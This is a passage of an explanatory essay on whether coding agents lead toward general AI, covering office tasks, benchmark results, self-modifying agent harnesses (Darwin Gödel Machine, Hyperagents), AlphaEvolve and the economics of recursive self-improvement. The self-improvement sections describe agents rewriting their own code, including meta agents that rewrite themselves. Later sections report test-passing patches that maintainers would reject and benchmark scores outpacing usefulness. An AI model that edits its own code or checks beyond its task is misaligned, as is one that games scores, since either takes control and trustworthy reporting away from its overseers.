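The models in these experiments are obsolete, but current coding agents use the same methods. Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compute answers by running programs and act by writing commands. *VoyagerVision* (2025) extends Voyager with images. Commercial agents now have libraries of skills too, although Voyager wrote its own. Anthropic's office agent includes skills for making documents and presentations, and OpenAI used "custom skills" when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex on office work.

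Agents now write programs even for work that people do by eye and hand. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents and people on the same assignments, chosen to represent 287 American occupations that use computers. PPC Land's *AI agents complete human work 88% faster but with significant quality gaps* reports that the agents used programming tools for 93.8 percent of tasks and relied on programs in every field, including writing and design. It also reports that they were much faster than people but their work was worse.

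### An office task, step by step

Suppose a hospital's finance manager asks an agent to compare last month's invoice from a nursing agency with the wards' own record of agency shifts, and to draft a memo about the differences. The invoice has 431 lines and the record has 412 shifts. Some of the work becomes code, and some remains a matter of judgement:

| Step | Becomes code | Stays judgement |
|---|---|---|
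| Understand the request | Nothing | Whether the manager wants a refund, an explanation or grounds for changing agency |
| Read the files | Load both tables and put the dates in one format | Which columns mean the same thing |
| Match the rows | Pair entries with the same nurse, date and starting time | Whether "K. Oneil" is Katherine O'Neill |
| Explain what is left | Find duplicates and try alternative dates | Which explanations are worth trying |
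| Check the result | Confirm that every entry appears exactly once | Whether the result is plausible |
| Write the memo | Insert the totals and a table | What to put first, and how firmly to accuse the agency |

Exact matching pairs 396 entries, leaving 35 invoice lines and 16 shifts. Another 11 pair up once the program treats different spellings as the same name. The last 5 shifts match once the program allows for the agency's habit of dating night shifts by the morning they end. Of the 19 remaining invoice lines, 12 are copies of lines the program has already matched and 7 correspond to no shift. At £310 a shift, the duplicates cost £3,720 and the other seven £2,170.

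A language model may be good at the steps in the right-hand column. It has probably read enough to guess that Oneil is O'Neill and that night shifts cause trouble with dates. But it cannot check these guesses by running the program, and a wrong guess can pass every check in the code. If the hospital employs both a Katherine O'Neill and a Kevin O'Neil, the program may pair the wrong entries and the totals will still add up.

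### Coding agents in the office

Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) reports that developers first used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for programming and soon used it for "almost everything else". According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, the company's own marketing and data teams had started using Claude Code instead of the chat interface. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, which is built on the same foundations but doesn't require users to be programmers. A user gives the agent access to a folder, and it can then turn a pile of screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses or draft a report from scattered notes.

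The developer Simon Willison had long regarded Claude Code as a general agent that only looked like a tool for programmers. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026), he argues that running code and terminal commands can accomplish almost any computer task, "provided you know what you're doing with it". Cowork relaxes that condition because its users don't have to know the commands, though they still have to know what they want done.

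Many managers worry about "workslop", AI output so full of mistakes that somebody has to correct it. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's answer, that Cowork has the same architecture as Claude Code, which engineers would not trust if its output needed constant cleaning up. This is not very reassuring, because engineers can run tests that catch many of an agent's mistakes before anyone relies on the code. A memo about nursing invoices comes with no tests, so the same architecture could produce much less reliable memos than code.

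Google has also put its coding harness, Antigravity, to use beyond coding. In Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind’s Logan Kilpatrick*, Kilpatrick, who runs Google AI Studio, says that coding "has proved to be the general purpose agent harness" and that Antigravity will power agents in Search and the Gemini app. He guesses that about 80 percent of the harness is the same for every use. He says most Google products are only at the "crawl" stage of becoming agents. His account is about the harness, though, not about whether training on code makes the model better at other work.

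OpenAI's figures bear more directly on that question, because the company published scores for a general model, a coding version of it and the coding model that followed. GPT-5.2-Codex was GPT-5.2 "further optimized for agentic coding", according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025). Seven weeks later came GPT-5.3-Codex, with which, OpenAI said, Codex could do "nearly anything developers and professionals can do on a computer". The company's own tests gave these results:

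| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, changes to software projects | 55.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line work | 62.2% | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified, tasks on a visual desktop | 37.9% | 38.2% | 64.7% |
| GDPval, professional work products | 70.9% | not reported | 70.9% |

GDPval consists of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, and the score is the share of tasks on which graders rate the model's work at least as highly as a professional's. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 15 points higher than GPT-5.2 on command-line tasks but no higher on GDPval. It ran GDPval at a higher effort setting than GPT-5.2 did, so the tie may overstate its relative ability. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as combining GPT-5.2-Codex's coding with GPT-5.2's reasoning and professional knowledge, which would mean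 its office skills came from the general model.

The large gain on the visual desktop is harder to interpret. GPT-5.3-Codex came close to the human score of about 72 percent, but GPT-5.2-Codex had scored almost the same as the general model, so further training for coding had made almost no difference to desktop work in the previous generation. OpenAI didn't explain the later jump in its announcement. The benchmark also requires a model to look at the screen, which is a different skill from writing programs.

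The next general model, by contrast, improved a lot at office tasks with little visible change on a leading test of software engineering. *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that GPT-5.4 scores 83.0 percent on GDPval, 12 points more than GPT-5.3-Codex, but only 0.9 points more on SWE-Bench Pro. The broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro may conceal some progress in coding. GDPval also has limits. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* reports that it covers only 47.8 percent of work activities, though the study found no benchmark with better coverage of both activities and skills.

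### Where programs do not reach

Voyager could play Minecraft by writing programs because other people had built an API for the game, a set of commands through which one program can control another. The Voyager paper leaves out a comparison with agents that watch the screen and control the game directly, because the research wasn't meant to solve perception or movement. An old hospital rota system may have no API, so an agent would have to read the screen and click. Current agents can often do this, but they lose much of the advantage of code, because a correction to 400 rows that takes one loop in Python may take hundreds of clicks.

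Access can also depend on permission. Cowork can use only the folders and connections to other services that its user shares with it. If the wards' shift records are on a server that the finance manager isn't allowed to access, even a better programmer could get them only by breaking in.

Some information isn't in any computer. Perhaps nobody worked the seven shifts the agency billed for, or perhaps a busy ward forgot to record them. The two files fit both explanations equally well, and only the people who were there can say which is right. An agent can email them, but it has to ask a useful question and judge whether an embarrassed ward manager has answered fully.

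OpenAI's announcement contains an unintended example. The company had GPT-5.3-Codex design a web page for a product to show that it handles vague requests well, and praised the page for including three user quotations instead of the earlier model's one. The quotations were presumably placeholders, since the demonstration had no users to quote, and a real company would have to get real ones from its customers.

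The page also shows how a model handles an unclear goal. GPT-5.3-Codex displayed the yearly price as a discounted monthly price, which many businesses would want. Such defaults work when the user's wishes are typical. A finance manager who writes "sort out the agency invoice" might want a refund or might want to avoid a quarrel with the only agency that can supply nurses at Christmas. GDPval's tasks are well specified, so its scores don't measure how well a model finds out what the user wants.

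Misha Laskin, who co-founded Reflection AI with Antonoglou, predicted in a 2024 Sequoia Capital interview that users would stop having to guide agents through each step but would always have to specify the goal (*Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*). Anthropic likewise advises Cowork's users to give very clear guidance about actions such as deleting files, because the agent may misinterpret their instructions.

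### General through tools, or general already

AlphaGo with a Python interpreter still couldn't compare the hospital's invoice with its records, because it couldn't understand the request. A language model without an interpreter would understand the request and could describe a sensible procedure, but it might well make a mistake somewhere in 431 lines. The interpreter makes the language model more reliable at a job it already understands. Gao and colleagues also found that the model needs some skill at coding before programs help. An early OpenAI model that was weak at code did better when it reasoned in prose.

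Laskin made a similar distinction on the podcast Manifold. Before language models, he said, RL had produced very powerful systems that each worked in one narrow domain. When he tried ChatGPT, he concluded that language models had already solved generality but not yet capability. He also warned that a model trained with RL may master the tools it trains with, such as a particular browser or code editor, but do worse with others unless its training is broad enough.

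That warning is in tension with his own company's prediction of seamless transfer. But the command line is an unusually broad tool to be tied to, because a model that has mastered it can run thousands of other programs, including many that were not in its training.

How much an office agent gains from better coding depends on what currently limits it. Writing better programs can solve the problem if the agent has trouble carrying out a plan, as with large numbers or 30 currency conversions, but not if it doesn't know whether the hospital wants a refund. OpenAI's comparison suggests that by early 2026 better command-line work was no longer enough to raise scores on professional tasks, although this is a single comparison from the company that sells the models.

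## How far AI that writes code can improve AI

An agent that can't do a job by writing a program for it might still be able to write the software for a better model that could do the job. Steinberger and Brin both rely on this possibility. A good programmer can clearly contribute to AI, but it is harder to say how much this would speed up AI progress, and whether AI would improve at anything besides programming.

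### Two kinds of self-improvement

People use "self-improvement" to mean several things. The survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* lists, among others, models that revise their own answers, models that train on data they generated themselves, and agents that rewrite their own code. Revising an answer improves that answer but does not make the model any better at the next question.

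Two processes matter most to the argument that coding could lead to general intelligence. In the first, a coding agent edits its own harness, the software around its neural network. The network stays the same, so the agent only gets better at using abilities the network already has. In the second, AI agents do part of the research and engineering for the next network. This could improve everything the model does, but each round requires training a new model, which costs far more than editing a harness.

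The quality of the evidence also differs. Researchers have run controlled experiments on agents that rewrite their harnesses, but most figures on AI doing AI research come from AI companies describing their own work.

### Rewriting the harness

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. A real coding agent can't produce such proofs. A new tool for running tests, for example, might help one model and hinder another, and nobody can tell which without trying it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) dropped the proof requirement and tested each change on a coding benchmark instead.

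1. An archive starts with one simple agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring are the likeliest choices, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature for itself.
4. The parent adds the feature to its own code. The result is a new agent, its child.
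5. The system tries the child on ten coding tasks, then on more if it does well. A child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards the others.

The researchers ran 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the modifications. The best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks, up from 20.0 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

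The changes were ones a competent engineer might make. The original agent could only view or replace whole files, while its descendants could view selected lines and replace specific text. They could also make several attempts at a task and have another model choose the best one. The resulting agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the leading open-source agent, which people had designed, but not as well as the best proprietary ones.

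Part of the measured gain is probably luck, because the researchers picked the best of many agents by their scores on the same tasks used to measure the gain. On Polyglot, the winning agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7 percent on the whole benchmark, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. The SWE-bench scores also come from a subset of the tasks and may be too high for the same reason.

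The improved harness also helped models that were not used to design it. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised the share of tasks solved on a set of SWE-bench tasks from 19.0 to 59.5 percent, and with OpenAI's o3-mini, from 23.0 to 33.0 percent. The harness that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, almost as much as the one that evolved on Polyglot. The harness that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, scoring only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench.

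Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed. When only the original agent made modifications, scores rose at first but soon levelled off. When the system kept only its latest agent, one bad change made all later progress harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

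### Why this works for code and not for poetry

The experiment rests on the stated assumption that an agent with a higher benchmark score is a better programmer, and that a better programmer is better at modifying itself. This is reasonable because the harness is a code repository, so editing it resembles the benchmark tasks. Progress levelled off early when the agents making the modifications did not improve, which supports the assumption.

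Getting better at most skills other than coding doesn't make an agent better at modifying itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of poetry. After 50 rounds of modifying its own code to write poems that a judge scores more highly, an agent might write much better sonnets but be no better at editing Python. Each round could still improve the poems, but it wouldn't make later rounds more productive.

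This gives coding an advantage as a starting point, because an agent that practises it also practises the skill it needs to improve itself. But the agent improves at coding, and the experiment doesn't show how it would get better at poetry or law.

Even in programming, improving an agent and solving benchmark tasks take somewhat different skills. Someone who improves an agent has to work out what is holding it back, while a typical benchmark task describes the fault. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of a whole "clade", meaning an agent and its descendants. This makes sense if an agent's own score only imperfectly predicts how good its descendants will be. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task.

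The *Hyperagents* experiment tried to remove the assumption altogether. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wrote the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next modification. They designed it for coding, and the agents couldn't change it. The newer system combines a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which modifies the code, in a single program called a hyperagent. The meta agent can rewrite any part of this program, including itself.

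The team tried this on two jobs besides coding. In one, the agent read AI research papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. In the other, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores over five runs, on test tasks that the system had not used during the search:

| System | Predicting acceptance | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
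| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to each job by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagent with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The hyperagent's lead over the hand-adapted system isn't statistically significant, but nobody adapted the hyperagent's improvement procedure to the task. On Polyglot, its score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, about the same gain as the original system's.

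The zeros for predicting acceptance are misleading. The initial agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required form. Guessing at random would have got about half of them right, so the gain in judgement is closer to 0.2 than to 0.7. The improved agent's score of about 0.7 is still higher than the 0.630 scored by a reviewer that other researchers had built by hand.

The team then tested its hyperagents on a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. With the initial meta agent, 50 rounds of modification did not improve the score. With a meta agent from the earlier experiments, the score rose from 0 to about 0.63. Transferring only the old task agent gave a score of 0.10, so most of the benefit came from the meta agent, which makes the improvements. The meta agents had written two tools that would be useful for experiments in any field: a program that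 compared scores across rounds, and a memory for notes such as which version had rejected too many papers.

But this transfer seems to have helped the hyperagents early on without raising the score they could eventually reach. After 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The language model, the tasks and the way the system scored them never changed.

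The hyperagent removes only part of the assumption. Its meta agent still makes every improvement by writing code, so programming remains useful whatever the job is. Every job also had a score, which came from conference decisions, a physics simulator or expert graders.

### Search guided by a score

An agent can also improve AI by working on other programs that AI systems depend on. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs for solving the same problem. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, a language model alters some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. Repeating this many times produces better programs.

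The language model doesn't need to be right often. If 999 of a thousand changes make a program worse, the evaluator discards them and the search continues from the one that helped. This makes an unreliable model useful wherever a computer can measure success with little compute.

The coding agent AlphaEvolve has worked on problems that are part of running and building AI. According to the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), these include data-centre scheduling, circuit design and the low-level routines that multiply matrices, which take up much of a neural network's computing time. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* adds that its targets include the training of the models it runs on. This work contributes directly to the next network, but it does so by speeding up a calculation that people had already decided to perform.

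Writing the evaluator may be the difficult part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led to valid solutions. The hospital rota would pose the same problem. If the evaluator measures only cost and rest periods, the search might find a very cheap rota in which the same three nurses work every Christmas. Someone has to notice this and change the score, because AlphaEvolve automates the search for a better program but doesn't decide what counts as better.

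### How much faster research becomes

Suppose coding takes up 30 percent of the time in a research project, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. In a project that used to take 100 days, the coding drops from 30 days to 3, while the other work still takes 70. The project now takes 73 days, so research is about 1.37 times faster.

In general, if coding is a fraction $f$ of the time and becomes $s$ times faster, the speed-up is

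$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a whole program gains when one part of it runs faster. The inputs here are illustrative, not measurements from any laboratory. Other values give very different results:

| Share of the time that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
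| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

In the first row, even a perfect programmer that finished instantly would make research only 1.43 times faster. Beyond a certain point, improving AI's coding speeds up research very little unless AI also takes over other parts of the work.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, so its estimates can be too pessimistic. When coding takes less time and effort, people write programs they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic reports that Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, so without Claude the company might well not have fixed the errors.

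Faster coding can also create work elsewhere. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck because there is so much more code to review. If reviewing the extra code added 7 days to the 73-day project, the speed-up would fall from 1.37 to 1.25.

The formula can also be used to check larger claims. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. If the mix of work had stayed the same, a fourfold gain would require AI to speed up at least 75 percent of it, even if it did that part instantly. Either the model was helping with much more than writing code, or the estimate was too high. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and notes that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

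### What Anthropic reports about its own research

Anthropic has published more detailed figures than most companies on how AI contributes to its work:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1×, 2024 | 8×, second quarter of 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, six months earlier | 76%, May 2026 |
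| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3×, May 2025 | About 52×, April 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise in code overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The success rates come from a Claude model that judged whether other Claude sessions had needed correction. These figures describe a large change in how people there write software, but they can't be converted directly into a faster rate of progress.

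The change is also much larger at Anthropic than in most of the industry. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft's chief executive put the share of AI-written code at about 30 percent in April 2025, and that a study of Python functions on GitHub found that AI wrote about 29 percent of those from the United States. Both figures are older than Anthropic's, so part of the gap may have closed since.

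Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster. This speed-up applies to the program, not to the pace of research, and it depends heavily on how wasteful the original code was. Anthropic advises against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison with earlier models and with people is more informative, and on this task Claude now far exceeds a skilled researcher. But the task suits AI unusually well, because Anthropic fixes the goal and a computer can measure success.

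The share of work that Claude leads covers more than coding. Anthropic measured it from internal records, including Slack messages, using a scale from Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where it "leads", it completes most of a task from a brief request while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution with nobody involved.

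In August, more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and 26 percent was at AL4. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that none of the work was fully autonomous. These figures are compatible with Claude writing over 80 percent of the code, because Claude may write every line of code for an experiment without leading the work if a researcher designs the experiment, explains each function to Claude and checks the results.

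OpenAI is also trying to automate research. It published an update on its efforts in early September, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

### Research judgement

Anthropic has also tested Claude on the parts of research that aren't programming, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. In one experiment, Claude agents investigated how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was 0 percent if the stronger model did no better than its supervisor and 100 percent if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week, while the agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing.

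The agents went beyond coding by designing every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents worked many more hours than two people do in a week. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells. If methods that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, a lab can't find good ideas through small experiments alone.

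Another test used real sessions in which a researcher worked with Claude on an open-ended problem. Anthropic picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, gave a model the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. A second model, which was shown how the session ended, compared this suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, as better 51 percent of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had reached 64 percent.

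Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a fair comparison, because it selected moments where the researcher had chosen poorly. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the model's suggestion would win about 42 percent of the time. The improvement between models is therefore better evidence than the 64 percent. It suggests that Claude is getting better at these decisions, not that it already makes them better than researchers do.

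### When progress feeds on itself

If AI makes research faster, the research produces better AI, which makes research faster again. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no increase in researchers or computing power. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people define it so differently.

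Their model has two main quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, $A$, describes how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. If a new method halves the computing needed, $A$ doubles. Capability, $C$, is how able the models are. The rate at which researchers improve the algorithms is $\dot{A}$. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. Progress in algorithms keeps accelerating if

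$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the effect of existing discoveries on new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors, it is well below 1 because people find the easy ideas first and each improvement then takes more effort. The second term is the contribution of AI. Better algorithms make models more capable, and those models then find better algorithms.

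Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first term is 0.4, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent gain in capability makes research 0.8 percent more productive. The sum is then 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.8. AI is helping considerably, but the growth rate still falls over time unless the laboratory adds people or computers. If models became more useful, so that a 1 percent gain in capability made research 1.4 percent more productive, the sum would be 1.1 and growth would speed up.

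Automating all AI research would not guarantee an explosion of progress, because good ideas could become harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them.

Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates different models on one scale, to estimate roughly whether AI's help with AI research could produce a self-sustaining acceleration. That would require each additional point on the index to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that since coding agents appeared, each point has added about 9 percent, which is substantial but not enough. Over ten points, productivity would multiply by about 2.4 at 9 percent and by about 4.0 at 15 percent.

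The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which may be too high. The return also seems to be rising. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the economists called their calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The overall pace of progress won't settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold, like the reproduction number of an epidemic, and concludes that AI could cross it before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be fast without AI crossing it. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that AI chips grow about 3.3 times a year and staff at leading laboratories two to three times a year, and much of the recent progress could come from these increases.

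Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical. It accepts that models will become central to AI development, but expects repetition and waste to grow as companies add agents and computing power, making progress closer to linear than exponential. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, though Anthropic's bottleneck in code review is the kind of friction it describes.

Another possibility is that AI speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls by at most half. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making a finished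 model run faster, and less with designing new networks, where checking an idea takes many more.

### Whether better AI research produces general ability

The best argument that coding agents can improve AI in other fields is that learning algorithms are general. The same pretraining procedure teaches a network about contract law, nursing and Python. If an agent finds a way to run that procedure with half the computing power, the developer can train a model that is better at all three, even if the agent knows no law. Developers can score the discovery automatically by measuring how well the new network predicts text it hasn't seen. This argument supports Steinberger's plan.

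But a model can predict legal text well and still give poor legal advice. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities need to improve for AI research to accelerate. The broad ones could lag if they depend on data that the research doesn't produce, such as records of how clients fared after taking legal advice. Progress would then be fastest in coding, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, though it might eventually spread further.

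Computing power is another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, while the other 90 percent went to experiments. An agent that can write a thousand experiments in an afternoon still has to wait for chips to run them, and someone has to choose which ones to run. Better algorithms ease this limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, but only if results from small models also hold for large ones.

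Anthropic responds to doubts about AI's judgement by arguing that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, rather than from rare insights. In that case, its researchers could make rapid progress even if Claude never learned to choose good problems. If choosing a direction took 5 percent of the work and AI did the rest instantly, the speed-up would be twentyfold by Amdahl's law. But experiments take time to run, so the actual speed-up would be smaller. Anthropic also suggests that judgement may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, and the test of next steps gives that view some support.

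A laboratory also has to know whether its new model is better at the work the laboratory cares about. It can check programming by running tests, but it may need experienced lawyers to read the model's legal advice, and better coding agents don't make those lawyers read any faster.

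## Work that has no automatic check

A company that needs lawyers to judge its model's legal advice will also struggle to train the model to give it. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and even Mehta and colleagues' fairly small coding run used 13,824 attempts. If a lawyer took half an hour to score each one, the work would take about 6,900 hours, or more than three years full-time. This suggests a general objection to coding as a route to AGI. Models become good at what they can practise, and for most work there is no quick, reliable way to score their attempts.

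### What makes a task easy to practise

This objection rests on an idea that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, explains in *Verifiability* (2025). Computers in the 1980s took over jobs that people could specify exactly, such as typing and bookkeeping. Neural networks, he argues, take over jobs whose results a computer can verify, because a network can practise those. To practise, a network must be able to start a new attempt and make many attempts efficiently, and an automatic process must be able to reward each one.

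The nursing rota meets all three conditions, but calming the family of a patient whose operation went wrong meets none. Each conversation happens only once, a hospital has few of them, and no program can measure how well one went. Karpathy expects such work to improve only through imitation of people or through generalisation, which he describes as keeping one's fingers crossed. A company that trains mainly on code and hopes for general intelligence is relying on that generalisation.

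Some tasks also take far longer to check than to do, as the AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His example is checking every statement in an essay. A model can write a briefing on employment law in a minute, but a careful reader may need a day to find its one false claim.

Karpathy later added a second condition, that a laboratory has to care about the task. The transcript in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), which an AI model tidied up for him, gives chess as an example. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, and he attributes much of the improvement to the large amount of chess in GPT-4's pretraining data, though some people took it for general progress. A model may therefore do badly at a task because nobody has trained it on that task, even if a computer could have scored it.

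Karpathy's own complaints about coding agents fit this account. He finds that their code often works but is bloated and awkwardly organised, and when he asked models to keep simplifying a small training program, they couldn't do it. He suspects that RL gives no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. These failures suggest that even within software engineering, training covers some skills and not others. He sees no fundamental obstacle to improvement here.

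### The over-practised programmer

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, described two hypothetical students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every available problem and becomes one of the best competitors. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are an even more extreme version of the first student, because their developers collect every existing competition problem and then generate more.

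Sutskever used the comparison to explain why models score well on difficult tests yet make elementary mistakes. A model may fix one bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first. He suspects that developers choose RL tasks with the published benchmarks in mind, so scores rise faster than usefulness. He also thinks models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and the two problems together could account for much of the gap between test scores and usefulness.

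The comparison is a weaker argument against Poolside than it first appears, because competitive programming consists of short, self-contained puzzles, whereas Poolside wants its models to practise long projects, which are closer to what the second student will do at work. Mehta and colleagues' office experiment also shows that practice can carry over between different kinds of computer work. Still, the analogy suggests that extensive practice in one field is a poor sign of ability in others. Two people with the same competition results can differ greatly in what they will learn next, and a coding benchmark wouldn't reveal that difference.

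### Reed's argument

Tom Reed has developed the objection furthest, in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that a data centre full of automated researchers, cut off from the rest of the economy, would quickly produce a system that could cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed expects the isolated researchers to improve their models' benchmark scores and mistake this for general progress.

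Reed's first premise is that a model, like a person, gets good at most things only by practising them. He cites the unevenness of current models and the way companies train them as evidence. Mechanize, a firm that builds RL environments, says an engineer spends a week building each one to correct a single failure observed in a leading model. Reed argues that companies wouldn't need to fix failures one at a time if practice generalised well. This is suggestive, but even if skills did carry over, companies would still buy these environments if direct practice was quicker.

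The second premise is that AI companies lack data that would let models practise most kinds of work. Code is unusual because the text is the work itself, so a model that correctly predicts the next line of a program has written that line. Most writing about other work is description, commentary or advice. Predicting the next sentence of a president's biography, for example, isn't practice at being president. Reed compares training on such writing to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He finds that Claude writes compellingly about strategy for the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

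Programming is less exceptional in this respect than he suggests. A contract is the lawyer's product just as a program is the programmer's, and the same is true of translations, grant applications and memos. But nobody can run a contract to find out whether it will survive a dispute in eight years' time. So the objection combines two properties, existing as text and having an automatic check, that don't always occur together. Contracts have only the first, board games have the second but their moves are rarely written down, and a negotiation with a supplier usually has neither. Code has both, so it is a convenient place to start but unrepresentative of other work.

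Reed's third premise is that better learning from the same data would not help, because for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist in a usable form. Even an efficient model can't learn without examples. He guesses that if there had never been an internet, getting AI to today's level at coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other work now lacks data, as coding would have without the internet.

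The fourth premise is that simulation can't fill the gap. He argues this partly because automated researchers couldn't tell whether their simulation was teaching the right thing. He cites METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests, and expects the problem to be worse where there is no real project to compare with.

The second reason is that some of the information doesn't exist yet. This argument comes from the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, who held that a central planner can't calculate what markets reveal, because people's preferences only show in their choices. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many nurses would work on Christmas Day for double pay. Some nurses couldn't say until they had the offer and knew their families' plans, so even a simulator trained on everything ever written about nurses could only produce an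 estimate.

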